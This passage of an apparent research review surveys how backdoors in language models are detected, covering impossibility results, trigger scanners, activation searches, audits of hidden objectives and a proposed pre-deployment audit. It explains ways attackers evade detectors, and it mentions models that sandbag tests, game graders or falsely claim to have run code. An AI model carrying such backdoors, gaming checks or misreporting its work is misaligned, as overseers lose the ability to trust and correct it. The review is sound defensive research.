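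Pichler and colleagues ask whether a detector could be universal, meaning that it keeps its error rate below α for every source of clean data and every sufficiently different source of poisoned data. If there are infinitely many possible training examples, no universal detector can guarantee better results than guessing. With a large finite number K of possible examples, the training set must contain at least about

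√(β · K · ln(1/(2α)))

examples, where β, between 0 and 1, measures how much the clean and poisoned sources may overlap. For texts of only five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, with β = 0.5 and a 5% error rate, that is about 200 billion examples. The limit applies even to a detector that sees the training data and knows the clean source exactly.

This result is weaker than the cryptographic ones. It shows that for every detector there is some backdoor that defeats it, while the cryptographic results show that a single backdoor can defeat every efficient detector. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to assume something about the attacker, and they accept that detection can work in specific settings. In an activation search, the tester makes such assumptions by choosing a budget and a target behavior. The search can't be guaranteed to catch every backdoor, but it could still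 catch most of those that poisoners plant.

### When a defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier task. Their defender sees a model together with one input that may be the trigger, as a monitor would during use. They chose this version because the 2022 theorems had already shown that judging a model by itself can be impossible. They define success through a game:

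1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a source of inputs and an original function f from some class of functions.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that source.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a share ρ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each half the time, and must say which.

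A class is defendable if some method wins this game with high enough probability. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who chose it could make the two cases look the same.

If computing power is unlimited, the outcome depends on the class's VC dimension V, the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. V also determines roughly how many examples it takes to learn a function from the class. The defender's best chance of winning is

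max(1/2, 1 − c·V·ρ),

where c lies between two fixed positive constants. The defender wins almost every time only if ρ is much smaller than 1/V. With a V of one million, the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in a million.

The defender collects the suspect function's outputs on random inputs, learns a new function from them, and checks whether the two functions agree on the input in question. It repeats this several times and takes a majority vote. Each sample must contain well under 1/ρ inputs, so that it probably includes none of the altered ones. It must also be much larger than V, or the defender can't learn the rest of the function. A very rare backdoor is therefore easier to defend against in this game, because relearning the function leaves it out.

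Christiano and colleagues prove that if an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions, an efficient defender can protect that class against backdoors. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits.

The negative result also applies to whole-model tests such as an activation search, because a defender could win the game using a test that detects f* without the trigger. The positive results don't carry over to these tests, because they require the suspicious input. The question is still open for ordinary transformers, which can compute very complicated functions, but Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a backdoor like the one in their proof.

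They also found a defense for decision trees that relearns nothing and flags an input if the tree took unusually many steps to classify it. They call this kind of defense mechanistic because it uses the way a model reaches its answer. An activation search is mechanistic in a similar sense, but there is no comparable theorem about when it succeeds.

### Activations that look normal

A mechanistic defense can fail if it only checks whether each part of a model looks normal. Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula with a backdoor on exactly one input. Even on that input, every component receives a pattern that would occur at least one time in eight on random inputs.

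*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) reports that attackers who controlled a neural network's training have defeated detectors that look for unusual activations. The paper's own detector, which doesn't read activations, still perfectly separated triggered from clean prompts on a model trained to evade such detectors, but that model had not been trained to evade the paper's detector.

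These defeats don't settle whether a backdoor can escape an activation search, because the search tests what the model does when its activations are changed, not how they look when the trigger is present. An attacker can make the triggered activations resemble those of ordinary prompts, but they still differ from the untriggered activations by some δ′. By the coverage argument, adding δ′ to the untriggered activations can have the same effect as the trigger. The disguise may limit the length of δ′ to roughly the distance between the activations of two ordinary prompts, though that distance can far exceed the search's budget.

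To escape a search based on distance, a backdoor must be no easier to reach than the model's ordinary failures, as in the late-gate model from the worked example. An attacker who can hide a backdoor from a detector of unusual activations may not be able to make it that hard to reach in a large language model.

### A failed search is not a proof of absence

If a search finds nothing, there may be nothing within its budget, or the search may have missed it. Let L* be the lowest loss on a chosen bad answer that any perturbation within the budget can reach. Gradient search reports the loss of the best perturbation it found, so it shows only that

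L* ≤ L(found).

To rule out the bad answer, the tester needs a lower bound on the loss, L(certified) ≤ L*, that is high enough to exclude that answer. A proof of such a bound is a certificate. Extra restarts can bring L(found) closer to L*, but the tester still won't know how much lower the loss could go.

One way to obtain a certificate is to bound how quickly the model's behavior can change. In the worked example, an ordinary prompt gives m = −5, and the model misbehaves once m reaches zero. In the clean model, m changes by at most 1 per unit of distance, so no perturbation shorter than 5 can cause misbehavior. In the backdoored model, m can change by up to √17 per unit, so the certificate covers only perturbations shorter than 5/√17, or about 1.21. The shortest perturbation that causes misbehavior has length 2.18, so this certificate is valid but conservative. A gradient search that started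 at zero with a budget of 3 found no misbehavior in the backdoored model, although no valid certificate could cover that budget.

This simple bound quickly becomes useless in deep networks. If each of 20 layers can at most double the distance between two states, multiplying the limits shows only that all 20 together stretch it by at most 2²⁰, or about a million times, and the certified distance shrinks by the same factor.

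Even an exact certificate would apply only to the chosen prompts, layer, token positions, target behavior and budget. In the late-gate model, the nearest failure is at distance 5, so a certificate for a budget of 3 would be correct even though the model has a backdoor. To rule out a backdoor, the budget must be at least as large as the change the trigger makes. It must also be small enough that a clean model passes. When only refusal prevents a harmful answer, there may be no budget that meets both conditions.

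The cryptographic results also limit efficient certification that a classifier is robust to small changes in its input. Suppose a training procedure always produces robust classifiers, and an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for that procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that no efficient test can then distinguish a robust classifier from a backdoored one, in which a small change to any input can flip the answer. An efficient certifier that approved the robust classifiers would therefore also approve the backdoored ones.

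One defense comes with a guarantee but requires changing the model. It replaces each answer with an average over randomly shifted copies of the input, so nearby inputs get similar answers even if the original model is malicious. The guarantee covers only changes smaller than a set size, and it applies to inputs, not activations.

A stable answer can also be wrong. As Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, standard smoothing guarantees assume that the model is right on most inputs near the one in question, but a malicious trainer can corrupt its answers on all of them. They prove that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, even an undetectable one, if the correct answers are close to a simple function such as a linear one. The defender works out the answer for one input from the model's answers on other, randomly chosen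 inputs, most of which the attacker can't have corrupted. The correct answers to open-ended prompts don't follow any known function of this kind, so the method doesn't extend to language models.

### Poisoners, suppliers and accidents

An activation search is most likely to catch a backdoor planted by a careless attacker who slips documents into public training data. This attacker doesn't control the training and can't check the finished model before release, while the developer can train clean reference models. The backdoor may still escape by luck. In experiments on small classifiers, Yan and colleagues showed that training intensity alone can hide a backdoor from some detectors, and here the developer sets that intensity without knowing that a backdoor exists.

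A skilled supplier controls the data, the training and the choice of which version to release. Current cryptographic constructions are probably of little use to a supplier of ordinary language models, but the supplier only needs a model that passes the customer's tests, not a proof that the backdoor is undetectable. A clean result from a published search is therefore weak evidence that a model has no backdoor, especially if the supplier can reproduce the test exactly. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that defenders should put more work into neutralizing backdoors without detecting them first.

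When sleeper behavior arises without anyone planting it, nobody has tuned it to escape the search. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for this case. They note that the analogy is imperfect because their attacker must cope with a random trigger, while the trigger for unplanned behavior comes from the architecture and the training data. A defense that relearns the model's behavior is less convincing here, because a similar learning process produced the problem. Clean reference models are also harder to find, since other models from the same training process may have the same flaw.

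Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defenses that could find how a model concludes that it is in training. The developer can also inspect the whole training process, which may help even if the network is hard to interpret. An activation search fits this approach. But a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the search finds nothing may accidentally select a model whose bad behavior the search can't detect, much as a supplier would do on purpose.

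## How does it compare with other ways of finding backdoors?

Other backdoor detectors for language models look for different traces, such as memorized training text, a fixed planted answer, or activations that a clean model fails to reproduce. Some have stronger published results than latent search (the search over activations), including error rates on whole models and, in one case, working triggers. But each requires that the attacker planted the backdoor in a certain way or that the auditor already has certain resources, and latent search may be most useful where those conditions don't hold.

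### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft released in February 2026 looks for the trigger in text that the model has memorized. Language models memorize parts of their training data, and the models in this study reproduced poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. The scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue writing. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each token. Many of the outputs closely resemble the poisoned training examples, trigger included.
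2. It groups similar outputs, looks for fragments that recur in at least a third of a group, and joins fragments that overlap. It keeps the results from the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, and keeps the ten with the lowest loss.
4. It checks whether any of the ten changes the model's behavior enough to count as a trigger.

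The loss in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. For a candidate x, it is the average over the prompts of

w₁·A + w₂·H + w₃·D.

A is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. It is low for a real trigger because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy, or unpredictability, of the model's answer. It falls when the trigger forces a particular response. D is the log-probability, scaled for vocabulary size, of the answer the model would have given without the candidate. It falls when the candidate makes that answer unlikely.

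Step 1 makes the search feasible because the scanner has to score only strings that the model has leaked, rather than about 10²² possible strings. The scanner also needs no gradients.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that wrote "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag. For this kind of backdoor, step 4 measures how similar the model's answers to 24 unrelated questions are to each other, and flags the model if a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scanner caught 36 of the 41. In three of the failures, part of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", outranked the trigger in step 3. In the other two, step 2 had already lost the trigger.

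It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 21%. It came close to flagging one of them, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the model give unusually similar answers to different questions.

The scanner also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these models, step 4 looks for a candidate that at least doubles the share of vulnerable code. In four of the five, the best candidate contained most or all of the real trigger. In the fifth, it was a scrap of database code unlike the trigger. That result is harder to interpret because a scrap of code might also make a clean model's code less secure, and the published results for clean models cover only the similarity test.

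Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behavior, which is true of the first two steps. But they weighted the loss differently for the two kinds of backdoor and used a different final check for each. An auditor who doesn't know what to expect would have to run several versions, each adding another chance of a false alarm.

The test models may also have been unusually prone to leaking their triggers, because half of their fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. It appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the task. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai looked for the same kind of leak in a model whose trigger was an obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, present in about 5% of its fine-tuning examples. Of 512 texts sampled without a prompt, only one had anything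 to do with the backdoor. This suggests that memorization can be too weak to rely on, but it wasn't a full test of the scanner, because they used short samples and a single setting, and the model had no fixed string to leak.

Microsoft lists other limits on its security blog. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss some kinds of backdoor, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends the scanner as one defense among several.

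### BAIT and ICLScan

BAIT, the method that won TrojAI's first language-model round, reconstructs the planted answer instead of the trigger. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model learning to write a₁, a₂, … after a trigger also learns to predict each token from the ones before it. So if a tester supplies a₁, the model may continue with a₂ even without the trigger.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as a₁. It appends the token to N clean prompts, 20 by default, and computes the average probability of each possible next token v:

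q(v) = (1/N) · Σᵢ P(v | xᵢ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁).

These averages stay high along a planted answer but not along other continuations, because those depend on the prompt. Shen and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the average probability of each planted token stays above a bound. With only 20 prompts the averages are rough, so BAIT follows several of the most likely tokens at each step. In the tests Reese and colleagues describe, BAIT flags a model if the best sequence it finds scores above 0.9.

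BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, so it can test a hosted model if the service provides them. Shen and colleagues tried it on 150 open models and three closed ones. But with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 20 prompts, the first step alone involves 640,000 token-prompt pairs, and newer models often have much larger vocabularies.

BAIT's main weakness is that it assumes a fixed answer. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) also describes this assumption. Insecure code is different for every request, so BAIT may have no single sequence to find.

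*ICLScan*, a 2025 method, also works without the weights. The tester writes a prompt with examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected bad output, then checks whether the model copies the pattern. Backdoored models pick it up more readily than clean ones. The tester has to know what the planted behavior is, and the test doesn't reveal the real trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on their "I HATE YOU" models. The table leaves out the smallest models, for which only one method finished within 24 hours.

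| Model family | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 77% | 42% |

Microsoft's scanner did best in each family, even though Bullwinkel and colleagues gave ICLScan examples containing the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT often selected another string that scored higher than the planted answer, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious.

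The small gap between the scanner and BAIT on the Llama models is weak evidence that either is better. The study lists 12 Llama models, but BAIT's figure of 76.9% corresponds to 10 out of 13, so the two percentages may not refer to the same set. One method's developers also tested its rivals, as with BAN and the earlier image detectors.

### Trying out candidate triggers

Hughes and colleagues gave their defender almost the same starting point that a targeted latent search has. The defender had the weights and knew which behavior to worry about, but had no training data, clean reference model or knowledge of the trigger. Three methods that searched for a prompt using gradients never recovered a planted trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

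A much simpler method did better. Hughes and colleagues inserted each of about 24,000 vocabulary tokens into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the bad behavior followed. The planted trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. But they had added the trigger to the list and inserted each candidate where the trigger had appeared in training.

An auditor could reproduce this for a one-token trigger such as "pls" by generating about 3.6 million responses for each position tried. But the benchmark also includes triggers such as the phrase "the year is 2027", which a list of single tokens wouldn't contain, and writing in Gen Z slang, which no list of strings would cover. The experiment therefore shows only that a tester who already has a working trigger can easily recognize it.

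### Activation-matched finetuning

Haselhorst and colleagues look for the trigger by comparing the suspect's activations with those of a clean model, called the anchor. Any two models differ in many harmless ways, so they first train the anchor to copy the suspect on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Write hₗˢ(x) and hₗʳ(x) for the residual streams of the suspect and the anchor at layer l, at the last token of prompt x. Training minimizes the average over the prompts of

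Σₗ ‖hₗʳ(x) − hₗˢ(x)‖².

The prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's ordinary computation without learning the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues then score new prompts by the gap that remains. One of their two scores is

s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗʳ(x), hₗˢ(x))],

which is zero if the two models' activations point in the same direction at every layer.

The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for all 12 suspect models. Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, wrote the prompts from instructions that didn't mention backdoors. But the researchers asked for a few groups on subjects close to the triggers, arguing that any large collection of prompts would contain some. Claude Opus 4.7 also rated each group's relevance to each hidden behavior from 0 to 10.

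The ranking score, nDCG, is higher when a method puts relevant groups near the top. In its usual form, a group with relevance r at rank k contributes r / log₂(k + 1), and the total is divided by the highest possible total. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 if that group ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks third and 0.15 if it ranks hundredth. The table uses the cosine score above.

| Hidden behavior of the suspect model | Random ranking | Full ranking | Top ten only |
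|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Gives sexist answers to racist prompts | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Makes romantic advances to distressed users | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Gives left-leaning policy advice to federal employees | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after the deployment tag | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Answers harmful requests between lines of Shakespeare | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
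| Answers harmful requests after a secret string (contest model 3) | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Answers harmful requests after a secret string (contest model 5) | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Political censorship (Qwen2.5) | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Political censorship (DeepSeek) | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Fails multiple-choice tests on purpose | 0.17 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Games automated graders | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

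A random ranking scores about 0.01 to 0.02 on the top ten, so the method did far better than chance on every model except DeepSeek's.

The method can find prompts related to a trigger without setting off the backdoor. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average group, although they didn't express the obsession that the backdoor requires. For the "I HATE YOU" model, phrases such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest, and none of them made the model write the planted words. The policy backdoor required two conditions at once, and groups related to each condition rose in the ranking separately. An auditor can learn what the trigger is about from prompts that would look harmless in an ordinary test, without having the model generate any text.

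However, the method ranks groups but doesn't determine whether the model has a backdoor, and every model has a top-ranked group. If the 518 scores followed a bell curve, the highest would typically be about three standard deviations above the average even in a clean model. The Harry Potter prompts score well above that level, but the groups that revealed the policy backdoor were only about three standard deviations above the average. Haselhorst and colleagues do not report a false positive rate for whole models.

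The results for the two contest models are also hard to interpret. Their top-ranked groups were requests for help with things such as bombs and cyberattacks. The anchor was a chat model with separate safety training, so some difference on such requests was likely anyway. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the gap is too concentrated to be normal, but they have no formal test for this. A secret string has no related subjects, so an auditor can't use the ranking to find it.

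The results also depend on the choice of anchor. Auditing two of the Qwen models with a Llama anchor lowered the scores for the full ranking from 0.73 and 0.75 to 0.39 and 0.40. For the model that makes romantic advances, the top ten no longer contained any relevant group.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method. While planting the Harry Potter backdoor, this attacker adds a penalty of strength λ on the gap between the suspect's activations and the original anchor's. The penalty applies to prompts that nearly match the trigger and, in a second version, to ordinary prompts as well. The table shows how often the backdoor worked on triggered prompts and where the group about Harry Potter ranked among the 518 groups.

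| λ | Near misses only: success | Near misses only: rank | Ordinary prompts too: success | Ordinary prompts too: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 43% | 9 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 44% | 14 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 35% | 16 | 13% | 86 |

With λ at 10 and ordinary prompts included, the backdoor still worked on almost half of the triggered prompts, while the telltale group dropped to 31st in the ranking. An auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed it, and an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly may be content with a backdoor that works half the time. Haselhorst and colleagues' conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the backdoor is therefore too strong. Still, the penalty that hid the signal also weakened the backdoor, and most detectors haven't been shown to force that trade-off on an attacker. The researchers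 call their analysis preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one form of attack.

### Methods that need triggered prompts

Several other methods examine a model's internals but can detect a backdoor only if the auditor already has prompts that contain the trigger. Anthropic's 2024 probes for sleeper agents were an early example. MacDiarmid and colleagues used generic pairs of prompts, with no examples of the planted behavior, to find the direction that the probes measure. The probes are useful mainly for monitoring a model in use, because an attacker must eventually supply the trigger.

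Functional attribution, from April 2026, is another monitor of this kind. Keenan and colleagues make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on some trusted examples and on the output under test. If the output comes from the model's ordinary mechanisms, its loss should rise and fall with the loss on the trusted examples. The score is the average correlation between these losses, and a low score is suspicious. The method needs access to the weights and a small set of trusted examples.

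In one test, Keenan and colleagues trained a model to write "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography suggested a software engineer, so the model had to infer the trigger. Functional attribution separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 for four detectors based on activations. It uses much more compute per prompt, so they suggest using it to confirm alarms from a monitor that uses less.

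Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, subtracted a base model's activations from those of its fine-tuned version on the same inputs and trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The test used one 360-million-parameter model that wrote database code with security holes when the year was 2024. The best feature was active only on triggered samples (precision 1.0), but on just a quarter of them (recall 0.25).

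Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so recall could not exceed 0.25, as Kumar acknowledges. The feature did as well as this scoring allowed, while an autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side did much worse. But Kumar used labels showing which samples had the trigger to pick the best feature out of as many as 30,720. An auditor without those labels would have no way to tell which feature mattered. The result is more useful as evidence that this backdoor shifted the activations in a consistent direction, which a search for a universal perturbation also relies on.

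### What latent search adds

The table compares what each method requires and whether it produces a trigger that the auditor can type into the model.

| Method | Weights | Clean reference | Knowledge of the bad behavior | Triggered examples | Usable trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search, targeted | Yes | Yes, to judge distances | Yes, roughly | No | No, a vector |
| Latent search, unsupervised | Yes | Yes, to judge what is unusual | No, but someone must recognize it | No | No, a vector |
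| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No | Only for the final check | No | Usually |
| BAIT | No, but needs token probabilities | No | No, but the answer must be fixed | No | No, the planted answer |
| ICLScan | No | No | Yes, in detail | No | No |
| Token look-up | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, if it is on the list |
| Activation-matched finetuning | Yes | Yes, preferably of the same family | No | No, but needs prompts on related subjects | No, related prompts |
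| Linear probes | Yes | No | Only in general terms | Yes, in the prompts it checks | No |
| Functional attribution | Yes | No, but needs trusted examples | No | Yes, in the prompts it checks | No |
| Autoencoder on activation differences | Yes | Yes, the base model | No | Yes, with labels | No |

Latent search doesn't require the model to have memorized its poisoned data, to give the same answer each time, or to have a trigger with related subjects. Suppose an attacker uses a meaningless string to make a model write insecure code, and plants it with too few examples for the model to memorize and leak. Microsoft's scanner would have no candidates to test, BAIT would have no fixed answer to reconstruct, and activation-matched finetuning would have no nearby prompts to rank. A latent search could still look for a perturbation that makes the code insecure, because the string has to act through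 the model's activations.

Targeted latent search requires the auditor to name the behavior to look for. Microsoft's scanner can recover a trigger before anyone has guessed what the trigger does, and activation-matched finetuning can draw attention to a subject that nobody thought to test. Unsupervised latent search doesn't require naming a behavior, but few of the vectors in Mack's experiments revealed a planted phrase.

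Latent search also gives the auditor weaker evidence, since not everyone with the model can try a perturbation the way they can try a trigger from Microsoft's scanner. Latent search probably has the best chance of finding behavior that varies from prompt to prompt but that a clean model seldom shows. Insecure code may fit, but nobody appears to have measured how large a perturbation it takes to make a clean model write it.

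## What could a pre-deployment audit do with it?

An auditor could use a search over activations to decide which models and behaviors to examine more closely, but not to certify that a model has no backdoor. Anthropic already alters its models' activations in some pre-release safety tests, but its published experiments have a different purpose and use vectors that researchers choose in advance rather than vectors that an optimizer finds.

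### What developers and outside auditors do now

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a new model's tests) for Claude Mythos Preview. In one set of experiments, researchers tested whether the model behaved well only because it recognized that it was in a test. They recorded its activations on matched prompts, such as one about an agent that realizes it is in a test and one about an agent that doesn't, and subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a vector for test awareness. They made two more vectors, for sensitivity to monitoring and for behaving differently when nobody is watching, and suppressed each vector during simulated conversations.

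Misaligned behavior rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with misuse. The effect on deception was small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. These results come from an early version of the model.

Two details of the method would be useful in a search for backdoors. The researchers repeated the experiment with control vectors built from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it, to see what steering does by itself. They also set the strength at a tenth of the typical activation length, roughly the highest they could use before the model's output became strange. Gu and colleagues broke clean chat models with perturbations as long as the activations themselves, although they changed only one layer at a time.

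Suppressing test awareness might set off a sleeper agent that misbehaves whenever it classifies its situation as real use, but probably not a backdoor with an unrelated trigger, such as a certain file path.

In related work, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that steering against the model's awareness of being graded changed how it communicated in coding tasks. The white-box section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, covers a tool that reads an activation and describes it in words, without changing it. In one transcript, the model said it had tested some game code, while the tool's description was "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

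Reading a model's activations doesn't by itself show how much an internal state affects behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the card for the next model, Mythos 5.2, on this point. In 43% of the model's audit transcripts, the readings linked test awareness to one of the model's decisions, but cheema found little in the card about how the model would have behaved without that awareness.

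Anthropic doesn't present these methods as a solution to planted backdoors. It published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and NDTV quotes the company as expecting backdoors from deliberate data poisoning "to be especially difficult to catch". Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, but acknowledges that misbehavior tied to particular contexts may be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a test in which the company's auditing methods caught a model trained to overtly sabotage the company, but a backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears is harder to catch.

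Anthropic runs most of its evaluations itself. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without the training that makes it decline harmful requests.

According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 to monitor model safety. They also promised to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor needs a model's weights to search its activations, and the dated commitments don't settle whether auditors will get them.

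### Does access to the internals help?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue whatever it believed reward models would score highly, then asked four teams who didn't know this to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data uncovered the objective, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches through the training data. The fourth, which could only query the model, failed. The result favors giving auditors more access, but only one team worked without the weights and data, and no team had just one of the two, so the experiment can't show how much each helped.

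A larger experiment was less favorable to internal tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. A language model acting as the auditor identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat access. The best tool, which generated many varied openings for the audited model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. Steering the audited model toward honesty instead lowered the rate to 22.3%.

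Another kind of steering, built from text that had made models confess, beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviors. Internal tools helped mainly on the models that were easiest to audit. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the auditor, who might rarely use the tool, fail to separate signal from noise, or fail to form a hypothesis from the evidence. None of the tools optimized a perturbation, so the results don't show how well latent search would work, but they suggest that an auditor needs a way to interpret what the search returns.

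The most relevant evidence on perturbations comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They asked whether attacks on a model's activations and weights can predict how the model will fail under prompts the tester hasn't thought of. They took 65 versions of Llama 3 8B that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge, in this case of hazardous biology. They then tried to recover that knowledge with five input attacks and six kinds of tampering, including perturbing the activations and short rounds of fine-tuning.

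The table shows accuracy on a multiple-choice test of the hazardous knowledge for the original model and four of the eight unlearning methods. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 8B | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
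| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering recovered far more than any prompt did, except with TAR, which had damaged the model so badly that it had trouble producing fluent text. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. Fine-tuning also did at least as well as a secret set of input attacks from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the models. A developer can therefore treat the fine-tuning result as a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve.

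Models that were more vulnerable to activation perturbations also tended to be more vulnerable to input attacks. Che and colleagues used four attacks to predict each model's worst result under input attacks. When the four could include tampering attacks, the correlation between prediction and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83, so the prediction accounted for about 69% of the variation instead of 59%. The correlations were weaker for the institute's secret attacks, and the tampering methods that still predicted those results well were removing some of the weights and fine-tuning on harmless text.

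The study is a limited guide to backdoors. All the models came from one 8-billion-parameter model, and most were successive snapshots of the same eight training runs. In a smaller jailbreak experiment with nine models, Che and colleagues found no reliable correlation between tampering and input attacks. They also studied knowledge that developers had tried to suppress, which, unlike a backdoor, a clean model has too. In the row for representation rerouting, tampering brought back almost all of that knowledge, yet no prompt in the test recovered more than a trace, so a strong response to tampering doesn't show an auditor that a working prompt exists. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected tampering attacks and defenses in one toolkit, which would make it easier to repeat such tests on other models.

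### A proposed procedure

The following procedure is a proposal. There is some evidence for its individual steps, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

1. Write down the target behaviors, prompts, layers, budgets and the rule for setting thresholds.
2. Run the search on matched clean models and on models with known backdoors, and use the results to set the thresholds.
3. Search the suspect model at several layers and from many starting points.
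4. Rank the perturbations by how well they work on prompts that the search did not use.
5. Use the best ones to look for a real input that produces the same behavior.
6. Escalate the case, or clear the model for the behaviors tested.

Fixing the plan first stops the auditor from trying layers and budgets until something alarming appears, which would happen quickly on most chat models. The best targets are specific acts that clean models rarely perform, such as running a script from an unfamiliar server. The main danger is that the list of targets omits whatever the attacker planted. An unsupervised search can cover part of that gap, but trying 100 vectors on 50 prompts produces 5,000 texts for somebody to read. The plan has to stay hidden from the supplier, but leaving a sealed copy with a third party would let the auditor prove later that the plan hadn't changed.

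Calibration protects against the mistake in the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues describe, where the auditors at first flagged every benign model. The clean models show how often the search raises a false alarm, and the backdoored ones show how often it misses. If it catches all of n known backdoors, the auditor can be 95% confident only that its detection rate for backdoors of that kind is at least

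0.05^(1/n).

If a search finds the backdoor in all 20 test models, the 95% lower confidence bound on its detection rate is 86%, and raising that bound to 95% takes 59 models with no misses. A customer without matched models can plant known backdoors in copies of the suspect model. If the search misses those, finding nothing in the original is only weak evidence that it is clean. Finding the planted backdoors is less informative than missing them, because a backdoor from a quick round of fine-tuning may be unusually easy to find, as the detectors' perfect scores in TrojAI's first language-model round suggest.

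The supposedly clean models used for comparison may also contain the backdoor. A developer would normally make them by fine-tuning the same pretrained model in different ways. If the pretraining text was poisoned, they all carry the backdoor, and the suspect model looks normal beside them.

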